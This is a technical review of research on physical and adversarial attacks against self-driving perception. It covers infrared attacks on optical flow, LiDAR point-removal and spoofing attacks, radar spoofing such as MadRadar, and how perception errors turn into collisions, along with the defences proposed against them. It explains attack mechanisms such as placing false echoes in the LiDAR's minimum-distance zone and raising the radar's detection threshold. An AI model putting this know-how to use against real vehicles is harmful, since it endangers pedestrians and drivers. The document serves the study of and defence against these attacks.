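You et al. break brightness constancy by changing infrared lights on the moving object between frames. The classical equation shows why this can work. Suppose the brightness on an object rises by 5 units per pixel from left to right, and the object moves 2 pixels to the right. The brightness at a fixed pixel then falls by 10 units, and the equation gives $u = 10/5 = 2$ pixels. If the lights add 10 units at the same time, the brightness at that pixel stays the same and the equation gives zero movement.

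The experiments tested RAFT and PWC-Net on a plastic plate moving along a track, 30 to 120 cm from the camera. The main score is 1 when the flow is completely blank. In one set of tests on RAFT, it rose from about 0.81 without the attack to 0.91 with it. The rise of 0.1 is more informative than the 0.91, because the score starts high, presumably because most of the scene is motionless. The attack weakened in bright surroundings and as the plate moved faster, although the plate's top speed was only 33 cm/s. It also requires a camera that records infrared light. The experiments show that newer networks have a physical weakness unrelated to stripes, but the test conditions were very different from those of a vehicle in daylight.

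Broader tests also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to reliability. Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues (2025) tested 57 trained flow models in *FlowBench* under nine attacks and 23 kinds of image degradation, and found that the most accurate ones lacked reliability. Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) found in *RobustSpring* that noise, blur or simulated weather affected all nine flow models they tested. They recommend measuring accuracy and robustness separately, because a model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly robust but useless.

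### Scene flow from LiDAR

*Scene flow* is the three-dimensional counterpart of optical flow, and driving researchers often calculate it from two consecutive LiDAR scans. *UniFlow* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent methods are accurate to within centimetres on popular driving datasets.

Oskouie, Moin and Kasaei (2024), in *Attack on Scene Flow using Point Clouds*, attacked networks that estimate scene flow by shifting points in the first scan. For one network, FLOT, the average error rose from 0.11 to 3.82. Shifting the points at random raised it to 2.38, so much of the increase didn't depend on optimising the shifts. Mahima, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *FlowCraft*, explain that changing a point's starting position also changes its correct flow, but the 2024 paper compared the results with the original flow.

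The 2024 paper also reports that RAFT-3D, which uses depth as well as colour, resisted changes to the image's colours far better than RAFT. But Hasenbalg concluded in a thesis that RAFT-3D is as vulnerable to whole-image attacks as optical flow networks are.

Mahima and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by altering only the second scan. Their attack moves points on vehicles and people to increase the flow error, with a penalty for distorting the objects' shapes. It raised the error of the network DeFlow to almost four times its normal value on one driving dataset and to 2.8 times on another. Scans altered to fool DeFlow raised the error of FastFlow3D by only 51%, but roughly quadrupled that of another network with the same design and different training data.

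With scans 0.1 seconds apart, an extra 10 cm of error corresponds to a false speed of 1 m/s. But the attack edits recorded data, and Mahima and colleagues leave physical versions to future work.

### No results from a complete driving system

None of these studies measured whether a car braked, steered or crashed, and no one appears to have published a test of a flow attack on a complete driving system. In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues listed only one physical attack on optical flow, the 2019 patch.

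The existing numbers are also hard to translate into driving errors. An endpoint error averaged over the image doesn't show whether the flow was wrong on a pedestrian the car had to avoid. The effect on driving would also depend on how much the planner relied on flow, since a car can get velocities from its tracker or radar too.

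## Removing or moving objects in LiDAR and radar data

In most of the attacks described so far, the sensor records the scene accurately and a neural network misinterprets it. An attacker can also send false signals to a LiDAR or radar so that the measurement itself is wrong. If a pedestrian is missing from the data, even a perfect detector can't detect them, and retraining the network doesn't help. The attacker doesn't need to optimise the attack against a particular network, but does need equipment near the road whose signals can reach the sensor.

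### Distance from the return time of a pulse

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time $t$ that a laser pulse takes to return. The light covers the distance twice, so

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The reflection from a car 20 m away returns after 133 nanoseconds, and a delay of another 10 nanoseconds would make the car appear 1.5 m farther away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which presents a more secure LiDAR chip, points out that an ordinary LiDAR can't distinguish a real echo from any other light that arrives while it is listening. The LiDAR takes the direction of a point from where its own laser was aimed. A false echo can therefore move a point nearer or farther along the beam, but not sideways.

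### Moving points out of an object's box

*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021) used false echoes to hide real objects, whereas early attacks had used them to create fake ones. Many LiDARs record only the strongest echo in each direction. If a stronger false echo arrives after the real one, the LiDAR records a point behind the object and discards the point on its surface. When enough points have moved out of the object's bounding box, the detector no longer finds the object.

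Hau and colleagues assumed that an attacker could move up to 200 points within a 10° sector, and they chose the points at random. The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100, for objects of moderate difficulty in the KITTI recordings:

| Object | PointRCNN, no attack | 60 points moved | 200 points moved | Point-GNN, no attack | 60 points moved | 200 points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
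| Car | 78.6 | 48.0 | 31.1 | 88.8 | 53.7 | 28.0 |
| Pedestrian | 54.9 | 32.0 | 19.0 | 70.3 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
| Cyclist | 56.3 | 19.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 27.0 | 3.7 |

Pedestrians and cyclists reflect fewer pulses than cars, so 200 points are a larger share of the points on each one. Nearby objects reflect more pulses, so the attack did much less damage to objects within about 11 m, which matter most for immediate braking. The researchers edited recorded data and did not send false pulses to a LiDAR.

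### Making points disappear

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to remove the points altogether. LiDAR measurements are unreliable very close to the sensor, and the car's own roof can cause stray reflections. LiDARs therefore discard any point closer than a minimum distance, usually between 5 cm and 1 m, and the driving software often applies a similar filter. In a *physical removal attack*, the attacker places a false echo inside this zone. The false echo is stronger than the real one, so the LiDAR records it instead. The filter then deletes the false point, so neither point reaches the detector.

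The sector that an attacker has to clear depends on the object's width $w$ and distance $d$:

$$\Delta\theta = 2\arctan\frac{w}{2d}.$$

In an indoor test from 2.5 m away, Cao and colleagues reliably removed every LiDAR point in a sector of about 45°. At a distance of 10 m, a gap of that size would be almost 8 m wide. A pedestrian 0.6 m wide takes up only 3.4° at that distance, and a car 1.8 m wide takes up 10.3°. The attack weakened outdoors as the distance grew, and it removed fewer points by day than at night.

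To test the effect on driving software, they removed points from KITTI recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, at distances of 6 to 28 m. They chose objects that the software normally detected with high confidence. The table gives the size of the sector at which detection failed, based on averages over the objects:

| Software | Measure of failure | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
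| PointPillars | Confidence below the threshold | 2° | 6° |
| Apollo | Confidence below the threshold | 3° | 15° |
| Autoware | All of the object's points gone | 8° | 23° |

Autoware groups nearby points into clusters and gives no confidence score, so the researchers counted only complete removal as a failure. This stricter measure may explain much of Autoware's apparent advantage. Adding a camera did not prevent the failures. With a 4° gap, three fusion models each found 4% of the pedestrians, down from 63–80%.

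The physical tests used lower speeds and shorter distances. When a person walked across the road 4 m in front of a stationary vehicle, all of the person's points disappeared while they were inside the attacked sector. In another test, a car with a LiDAR drove towards a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, starting 5 m away. The attack had a 92.7% success rate at removing at least 90% of the cone's points and an 83.6% success rate at removing all of them. The LiDAR was the Velodyne VLP-16, a 2016 model that most earlier studies had also used.

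### Defences that expect some points to remain

Cao and colleagues tested their attack against two existing defences. One of them, CARLO, detects false vehicles by checking whether an object blocks the laser beams behind it, as a solid object would. It has nothing to check when an object is missing, and the attack succeeded every time the object was fully removed. CARLO also made partial removal easier. The sector needed to hide a vehicle shrank from 8.8° to 8.0° on average, because CARLO sometimes misclassified the remaining points as a false object and deleted them.

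The second defence looks for shadows, which are areas of ground with no points because an object blocks the laser. A shadow without a detected object suggests that something is hidden. But this method also relies on finding some of the object's points in front of the shadow. It detected none of the attacks on 80 fully removed objects.

The researchers then proposed two defences. One compares the shadows in a scan with those that the detected objects should cast. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes. The other, which is simpler and worked better, raises an alarm if the scan has no points across more than 1° horizontally. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, and it raised false alarms in only 0.02% of about 7,480 normal KITTI scenes. At ten scans per second, even that rate would mean about seven false alarms an hour, so a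 car would probably need to wait for several alarms in a row before braking.

The gap check works only if the attack leaves a gap, so it doesn't work against Hau and colleagues' attack, which keeps the displaced points in the scan.

### Newer LiDARs stop the precise attack

Physical removal also requires the attacker to predict when the LiDAR will fire each pulse. Many newer LiDARs make this difficult through features designed to prevent interference between neighbouring LiDARs, not attacks. With *timing randomisation*, the LiDAR slightly varies when it fires. With *pulse fingerprinting*, it sends pulses in a recognisable pattern, such as a pair with a particular gap, and ignores echoes that don't match.

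In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) used nine LiDARs to test how well these features work. On the VLP-16, their improved equipment removed points across 85°, almost twice the angle covered in earlier work. The attack lost little strength outdoors or at distances up to 10 m, and they attribute the decline seen in earlier work to poorly focused light. But physical removal worked on none of the newer LiDARs.

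They therefore developed *high-frequency removal*, which needs no prediction. The attacker floods the LiDAR with so many pulses that a false echo arrives whenever the LiDAR is listening. The real points move to random distances, and some disappear because they fall outside the LiDAR's range. This table gives the share of points removed within the affected sector:

| LiDAR | Protection | Physical removal | High-frequency removal |
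|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | Not possible | 79.9% |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | Not possible | 91.3% |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | Not possible | 24.8% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | Not possible | 2.1% |

Timing randomisation offered little protection against the flood of false pulses. The Helios's low figure is mainly due to its unusually tall field of view, and near the centre it lost points at a similar rate to the other sensors. Fingerprinting worked much better, because a false pulse had to match the pattern by chance. In an outdoor test of high-frequency removal, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than ten seconds.

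Randomisation makes it harder to create a false object, since the attacker can no longer control where the points appear. The typical position error ranged from 1.5 m to 110 m, depending on the LiDAR. The benefit depended on the detector's training data. For PointPillars trained on Apollo's data, the success rate of false vehicles fell from 88% to an average of 10%. For the same design trained on nuScenes, it stayed at 100%, probably because that version reports a vehicle from as few as ten points.

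### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

In 2025, the same group tested removal at road speed. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed at an approaching car from up to 110 m away. They also adapted high-frequency removal to fingerprinted LiDARs by concentrating the false pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scans the target. This makes an accidental match with the fingerprint more likely, but the attacker needs to know roughly how the LiDAR scans. In stationary tests within a 20° sector, the adapted attack removed 96% of the XT32's points and all of the points from the Hesai AT128, another fingerprinted model. The original version had removed at most about 20%.

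For the driving tests, a pedestrian stood 2 m beside the lane on a closed road. These are the results at 60 km/h, from four drives with each LiDAR:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
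| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

On the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 m away, about its braking distance at that speed. The result for the AT128 is weaker than it looks, because between 20 and 30 m the detector missed the pedestrian in about half of the scans with or without the attack. The attack's equipment sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's sparse beams, and the attack skipped those scans.

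Speed made little difference to the success rate. But a car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds at 60 km/h, so each cell in the table is based on only about 2.4 seconds of driving.

The researchers also attacked a vehicle running Autoware, which failed to detect a mock parked car and hit it. According to Sato and colleagues' project page, this test used the older VLP-32c LiDAR and was run at 5 km/h to avoid damage. No removal test therefore combined high speed, a modern LiDAR and automated driving.

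### Distance and velocity from a radar chirp

Car radars usually send out *chirps*, radio signals whose frequency rises steadily at a rate $S$. An echo from distance $d$ returns after $2d/c$, and by then the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies is $f_b = 2dS/c$, which gives

$$d = \frac{c\,f_b}{2S}.$$

For velocity, the radar compares the echoes of successive chirps. If an object moves at relative velocity $v$ and the chirps are a time $T_c$ apart, the echo's path changes by $2vT_c$ from one chirp to the next. This shifts the phase of the wave, its position within a cycle, by $\Delta\varphi$. With wavelength $\lambda$,

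$$v = \frac{\lambda\,\Delta\varphi}{4\pi T_c}.$$

A car radar measures an object's velocity separately from its distance, using the change in phase between echoes. The radar's wavelength is about 4 mm. An object moving at 5 m/s covers 0.1 mm in 20 microseconds, which is far too little to measure as a change of distance. But the echo's path changes by 0.2 mm, a twentieth of a wavelength, so the phase shifts by 18°. A camera or an ordinary LiDAR has to compare positions over time to estimate velocity.

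### Why the two measurements must agree

A false radar echo therefore has to satisfy two measurements at once. Over a short time $\Delta t$, a real vehicle's distance changes by approximately

$$d_{k+1} - d_k \approx v_k\,\Delta t.$$

Some earlier attacks made an object appear to move by changing only its distance. The phase still corresponded to the old velocity, so the radar could detect the attack by simply comparing the change in distance with the velocity. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, forged both distance and velocity. The delay of the false echo sets the distance and the phase change between chirps sets the velocity, so an attacker can control them independently.

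They demonstrated two scenarios. In the first, a car 60 m ahead appeared to brake at 10 m/s², although its distance and relative velocity did not change. For that deceleration, the two false measurements have to follow this course:

| Time | False distance | False relative velocity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 0 m/s |
| 1 s | 55 m | −10 m/s |
| 2 s | 40 m | −20 m/s |
| 3 s | 15 m | −30 m/s |

If the attacker had forged only the distance, the last column would be zero throughout, even though the car appeared to come 25 m closer in the third second alone. In the second scenario, the car ahead appeared to accelerate away at 10 m/s², which could cause the following car to speed up towards it. Komissarov and Wool ran each scenario 15 times, and the measured values closely followed the intended curves.

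They describe both movements as consistent with the laws of physics. Braking at 10 m/s² is a hard emergency stop, but few cars can accelerate at that rate, which would take them from rest to 100 km/h in 2.8 seconds. A plausibility check might therefore flag the acceleration. A gentler acceleration would avoid this problem.

The demonstration took place in a laboratory with cables connecting the two radars, which avoided the problems of aiming, interference and real movement. Both devices were programmable radios operating at a much lower frequency than car radars, and the attacker knew the victim radar's settings in advance.

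### MadRadar adds, removes and moves detections

Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) removed the last of these advantages with *MadRadar*, a black-box attack that receives a few of the radar's transmissions, estimates their timing and shape, and predicts when the next one will begin. The prediction has to be very accurate, since an error of 20 nanoseconds misplaces a false object by 3 m.

To add an object, MadRadar imitates the echo that the object would produce, with matching distance and velocity. Removing an object is harder, because the attacker can't cancel the real echo. MadRadar exploits the way the radar decides which echoes to report. The radar arranges echoes in a grid of distances and velocities, and many radars report a cell only if it is much stronger than the average of the cells around it:

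$$\text{report if}\quad P_{\text{cell}} > \alpha \cdot \overline{P}_{\text{neighbours}}.$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 10, the real echo has a strength of 50 and the neighbouring cells average 1. The threshold is 10 × 1 = 10, so the radar reports the object. If the attacker spreads a weak false signal over the area and raises every cell by 7, the object's cell rises to 57 but the threshold rises to 10 × 8 = 80, so the radar no longer reports the object. This example applies the standard detection rule to invented numbers. To move an object, MadRadar removes the real detection and adds a false one elsewhere at the same time.

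Hunt and colleagues first simulated realistic car radars. More than 90% of attempts to add an object succeeded, and 90% of the added objects appeared within about 1.3 m of the intended distance and 0.12 m/s of the intended velocity. When the attacker was 75 m from the radar, removal worked well only on objects more than about 25 m from the radar, because the echoes of closer objects were stronger than the attacker's signal.

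They then built a prototype that attacked in real time. Like the 2021 demonstration, it used a home-made victim radar that ran at a lower frequency and could separate objects only if they were about 6 m apart. In 100 trials, 90% of the false objects were within 9.7 m and 1.8 m/s of the intended distance and speed. The larger distance errors roughly match simulations of the same equipment, but the errors are too large to place a car reliably in traffic.

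The road tests used real vehicles:

| Test | Real movement | Radar's output under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Removal, stationary radar | A car drives away at 9 m/s | No car, from about 50 m onwards |
| Move, stationary radar | A car drives away at 9 m/s | A car approaching at 10 m/s |
| Move, both vehicles driving | The attacker's car pulls away | A car approaching at 12 m/s |

In the third test, the attacker's equipment was in the boot of the car it was hiding. The forged approach had matching distance and velocity, so comparing the two, which exposes a distance-only attack, would not have revealed it. These were individual demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often they succeeded. The researchers processed the victim radar's data afterwards, and no car braked or steered in response. MadRadar can't forge an object's direction, so the attacker has to be in line with the false object.

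### What randomisation protects

Komissarov and Wool proposed randomising the phase or frequency of a radar's chirps so that an attacker couldn't imitate them. They did not test this, and they noted that the evidence for frequency changes came only from simulations. Hunt and colleagues tested a related defence, randomising the start time of each transmission, which made the false object's position much less accurate. But when MadRadar detected the randomisation, it spread its signal over a far larger range of distances and velocities, and the radar again missed the real car.

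LiDARs with timing randomisation had the same weakness. An attacker must predict the signal's timing to create a convincing fake vehicle, but can hide a real one by covering every possible timing. Randomisation therefore protects better against fake objects than against hidden ones.

Fingerprinting can also help against removal, as the XT32's result showed, but the adapted attack of 2025 demonstrated that its protection is limited. A more complex fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would need more pulses. The extra pulses would either raise the total laser energy, which could endanger people's eyes, or divide the same energy into weaker pulses, which would shorten the LiDAR's range.

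Komissarov and Wool suggest another possible radar defence, which is to look for echoes that start weak and suddenly become stronger. The attack system in the 2021 demonstration would produce this pattern because it listened to the first few chirps of each transmission before sending false ones. They warn, however, that weather and fading signals can also change the strength. Comparing the radar data with a camera or LiDAR could also reveal a false object, though less reliably in fog or heavy rain, when the car depends most on its radar.

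Newer LiDAR proposals work on the raw signal, before the sensor reduces it to points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that a flooded point cloud is too close to random noise to recover the scene from, so it tries to rebuild the points from the full recorded waveform of the returning light. The chip described in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* chooses new random parameters for every shot and aims to use only echoes of its own laser. Its designers assume an attacker who knows how the defence works but can't predict those parameters, a more demanding test than the one CARLO and the shadow check failed.

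## How perception errors become braking, violations or collisions

A sticker, a false laser echo and an oddly shaped traffic cone can all remove an object from the planner's list. The car's response depends mainly on features of the error, such as how long it lasts and how close the missing object is. Some studies therefore compare errors instead of attacks, and examine how each error affects driving.

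### A graph from the sensor to the road

Zhang, Luo and colleagues draw each attack in their survey as a *system error propagation graph*. The graph starts with a physical attack, continues through errors in the car's software and ends with a physical result, such as a collision or hard braking. Each arrow between steps has a condition, and the attack affects the car's driving only if every condition along the path holds.

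The conditions refer to six attributes of an error:

| Attribute | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How exactly the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | Whether the error affects one frame, some frames or every frame |
| Intensity | Whether the error is larger than the system's ordinary faults |
| Dynamic target | Whether the attacked car is moving |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error changes over time, as a false movement does |
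| Distance | How close the error is to the attacked car |

A perception error normally keeps its attributes from one processing step to the next, but tracking can make it more continuous and trajectory prediction can place it closer to the car. If the car combines several sensors, the error carries through only if the attacked sensor dominates the combined result. The error can then cause braking or a collision only if the car is moving and the error is close to it.

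Here are three of the paths, for attacks with a printed patch:

| Step | Missed detection | Depth error | Hijacked track |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | The camera detector misses the object in every frame | The estimated distance is badly wrong in some frames | The detector shifts the object's box precisely in some frames |
| Condition | The car relies on its camera | None listed | The car relies on its camera |
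| Next error | The planner's list lacks a nearby object | The planner uses the wrong distance | The track keeps a false velocity, and the predicted path is wrong |
| Result | Collision | Collision or braking | Braking or collision |

Suppose again that a van is 30 m ahead. An attack that hides the van must work the most continuously, and it fails if a LiDAR also detects the van and the fusion system relies on the LiDAR. An attack that distorts depth can be less exact and less continuous, because the car may still brake late if its system places the van at 50 m in most frames. An attack that hijacks the van's track must be the most precise, but only in some frames.

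Two of the paths end in "collision or braking" because none of the six attributes records the direction of an error. An error that makes a van seem too far away has the same attributes as one that makes it seem too close, but usually the opposite effect.

The graph is also qualitative, so it gives no probability for any step. Fifteen vehicle-security researchers each checked a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. Researchers had tested, with sensor fusion in place, only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, so the condition on fusion remains untested for most attacks.

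### Details of the software that stop or spread an error

Researchers often connect a published detector, tracker and predictor and treat the result as a driving system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues warn that real software contains extra rules that change the outcome. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting its movement. It uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings, and otherwise predicts movement mainly from the lanes.

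Apollo may also skip prediction for an object that moves too slowly. This is a problem for the attack that places cardboard beside a parked car, because that attack relies on a small position error causing a large prediction error. According to the survey, Apollo would not predict a path for the parked car. If the false speed stays below Apollo's limit, the same rule might also weaken the camouflage that makes a parked car seem to pull out.

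Both Apollo and Autoware take an object's class into account when they match detections to tracks, so a wrong class can damage the motion estimate even when the box is in the right place. The researchers switched a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in nuScenes data. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and deleted the car's track, along with its history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car had no predicted path.

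In a second demonstration, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and a fusion detector missed a vehicle 10 m away. In a third, they shifted the automated car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre, and the predictor forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. These single examples show that an error can spread in this way, but not how often it would.

### Errors injected between perception and planning

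Researchers can compare errors more directly by skipping the attack and changing the information the planner receives. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, using 18,356 simulated crossings of one intersection without traffic lights. They call the false information "hallucinations".

The automated car started 250 m from the intersection. Five other cars with right of way approached from the left at up to 54 km/h. The automated car's controller predicted when the intersection would be free, chose a gap and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap.

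In 9,661 of the runs, the software injected one of six kinds of error. The other 8,695 had only the simulator's normal sensor noise, and about 1.3% of them ended in a collision. The paper reports how each error changed the odds of a collision, and the approximate rates below follow from those odds:

| Error | What the planner received | Odds compared with no error | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
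| Missed detection | One crossing car was missing | 5.2 times | 6% |
| Blind region | All cars within a 40° to 60° sector were missing | 4.9 times | 6% |
| Angular error | All positions were rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times | 3% |
| False object | A car that did not exist | 2.2 times | 3% |
| Delay | Positions were 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.8 times | 2% |
| Distance error | All distances to the intersection were wrong by the same percentage | 1.5 times (not significant) | 2% |

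Failing to detect objects was the most dangerous error. Distance errors, which could be as large as 100%, seem harmless by comparison, but their effect is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds to almost a tripling.

The odds of a collision also depended on the direction of the rotation, the length of the delay and which car was missing or false. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but 0.29 seconds made no detectable difference. The odds were 6.1 times the baseline when the missing or false car was first in line, and about a quarter of the baseline when it was third. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout and timing of this particular crossing.

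Errors that lasted the whole run multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9, compared with 2.3 for errors that came and went. The probability of an error mattered even more. At 1% or 5%, collisions were about as common as without errors, but at 50% the odds were 8.5 times as high.

These figures understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. In the tests of lasting errors, a single random draw at the start of each run decided whether it would contain an error, and only about 18% of runs did, averaged over the five probabilities the researchers used.

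The same arithmetic casts doubt on another of the paper's results. With the injection software on, the average closest distance to another car fell from 8.62 m to 7.02 m, and for lasting errors it fell by 1.73 m. But even if the cars had touched in every run that contained an error, the average could have fallen by at most 0.182 × 8.62 = 1.57 m, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results seem more reliable, because rare errors left the collision odds near the baseline, as expected.

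The errors were also random, whereas an attacker would choose the moment and the car. The study did not report how often the automated car stopped for no reason, so its results can't be used to compare the errors that cause needless braking.

### When one network plans the path

Zhang, Luo and colleagues leave *end-to-end driving* out of their graph. In an end-to-end system, one network turns sensor data into a planned path, so there may be no list of objects to check for the error.

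In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two complete driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. Both combine several cameras with LiDAR. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning each steering or braking decision changed what the sensors recorded next. The paper lists three earlier studies of complete driving models. All three used camera-only models, and only one ran closed-loop tests, which included no other traffic.

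The researchers simulated three attacks on the camera images and left the LiDAR data intact. One blurs the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another adds faint patterns designed to make object detectors report objects that aren't there. The third imitates electromagnetic interference, which fills parts of the image with coloured strips. All three are black-box attacks that work without querying the driving system. The camera produced 20 images per second, and the attacks altered every image, every fourth or every eleventh.

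The *driving score* combines progress with safety:

$$DS = R \times \prod_j p_j,$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed and each violation $j$ multiplies the score by a penalty $p_j$. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

The route was 1.13 km long, with dense traffic. These are the scores over all the settings of each attack:

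| System and attack | Settings tested | No attack | Average under attack | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 3 | 100 | 18 | 0.1 | 36 |
| Transfuser, false objects | 6 | 100 | 29 | 1.1 | 60 |
| Transfuser, coloured strips | 9 | 100 | 44 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Interfuser, blur | 3 | 74 | 33 | 1.5 | 70 |
| Interfuser, false objects | 6 | 74 | 52 | 35 | 70 |
| Interfuser, coloured strips | 9 | 74 | 68 | 12.6 | 100 |

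Blur did the most damage, and the damage increased with the number of images blurred. Transfuser received correct LiDAR data throughout, but with every image blurred it still had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before getting stuck. It had two collisions when only every eleventh image was blurred, about two per second.

The other attacks had irregular effects. The strongest coloured strips did not change Transfuser's score when they appeared in every fourth image, but cut it to 21.6 when they appeared in every eleventh. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack. It drives so cautiously that it ran out of time on the normal route, but it reached the end under some attacks. The paper gives one score per setting, although the same simulation can turn out differently each time, so small differences between scores mean little and the large falls under blur are more convincing.

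Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which checks the planned movement against a map of nearby objects. This suggests that a separate check helps even when one network handles most of the driving, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

The driving score also doesn't distinguish between stopping and crashing. Transfuser's lowest score, 0.1, came from the run with 11 collisions. Its second lowest, 0.3, came from a run with strong strips in every image, in which the car covered about 3 m of the route and had no penalised violations.

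### Detecting the altered images

Sahu and colleagues also built AD², a detector that works without access to the driving network. It compares the overlapping views from three cameras with each other, and each set of images with the previous one. It then labels the latest images as normal or as one of the three attacks.

AD² made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a different route, while an earlier detector, CyberDet, was 98.1% accurate. AD² took 0.16 milliseconds per sample and CyberDet took 0.26, both negligible when images arrive every 50 milliseconds.

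The perfect score is less impressive because AD² had trained on examples of the same three attacks in the same simulator. A method that learned only from normal images was about 40% accurate. It could distinguish blurred images from normal ones, but not images from the other two types of attack, so an unfamiliar attack might well escape detection. The test produced no false alarms, but it included only 1,780 normal samples, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. At that rate, a detector that checked every image would raise roughly 120 false alarms per hour.

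The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about the detector, or what the car should do after an alarm. They suggest a backup controller that parks the car safely.

### Late braking and needless braking

In a simple case, the direction of the error decides the outcome. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h towards a stationary obstacle and brakes at 6 m/s² at the last possible moment, 16 m away:

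| Perception error | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 m | The car stops at the obstacle |
| The obstacle seems 25% farther away | 13 m | Impact at 22 km/h |
| The obstacle is hidden until 8 m | 8 m | Impact at 35 km/h |
| The obstacle seems 20% closer | 20 m | The car stops 4 m early |

In simulations described earlier, cars running Apollo hit vehicles that blended into the background of a stereo depth map, and they braked hard for parked vehicles whose hijacked tracks moved into the lane.

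Hiding an object doesn't always delay braking. The original stop-sign patches caused no violations in simulation, and some commercial cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once. An attack can also keep a car from driving at all, as coloured strips did to Transfuser by damaging its images.

False objects can also cause collisions. In the intersection study, a false car more than doubled the odds of hitting a real one. The controller was choosing a gap in traffic, so the false car probably made it adjust its speed and arrive at the wrong moment. Patterns meant to create false objects also led to as many as seven collisions for Transfuser in a single run, but Sahu and colleagues did not check whether Transfuser treated the patterns as objects or whether the altered pixels disrupted its driving in some other way.

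Needless braking isn't safe either if another vehicle is close behind, as the rear-end collision in the π-Jack simulations showed.

### No known attack behind a road accident

A web and news search in December 2026 found no accident on a public road that anyone had attributed to an attack of this kind. The search did not cover the crash files of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration or National Transportation Safety Board, so an attack could still appear in those records.

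The closest match was a research finding, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 159*. Tencent's Keen Security Lab used adversarial patterns to expose weaknesses in the lane recognition of Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla questioned whether the attacks were practical on real roads.

Ordinary perception failures have caused accidents, though. Nascimento and colleagues list reports of Waymo cars that failed to detect chains and poles, Cruise cars that hit pedestrians, and Teslas that braked for objects that weren't there. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) treats Cruise's accidents as a safety problem and describes attacks on perception as "theoretical security concerns".

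A real attack could be hard to recognise because its effects resemble accidental perception failures. A car that brakes when nothing is there, or fails to detect a pedestrian, leaves much the same driving record whether or not an attacker caused the error. Investigators would probably need the raw sensor data or the adversarial patch to tell the difference.
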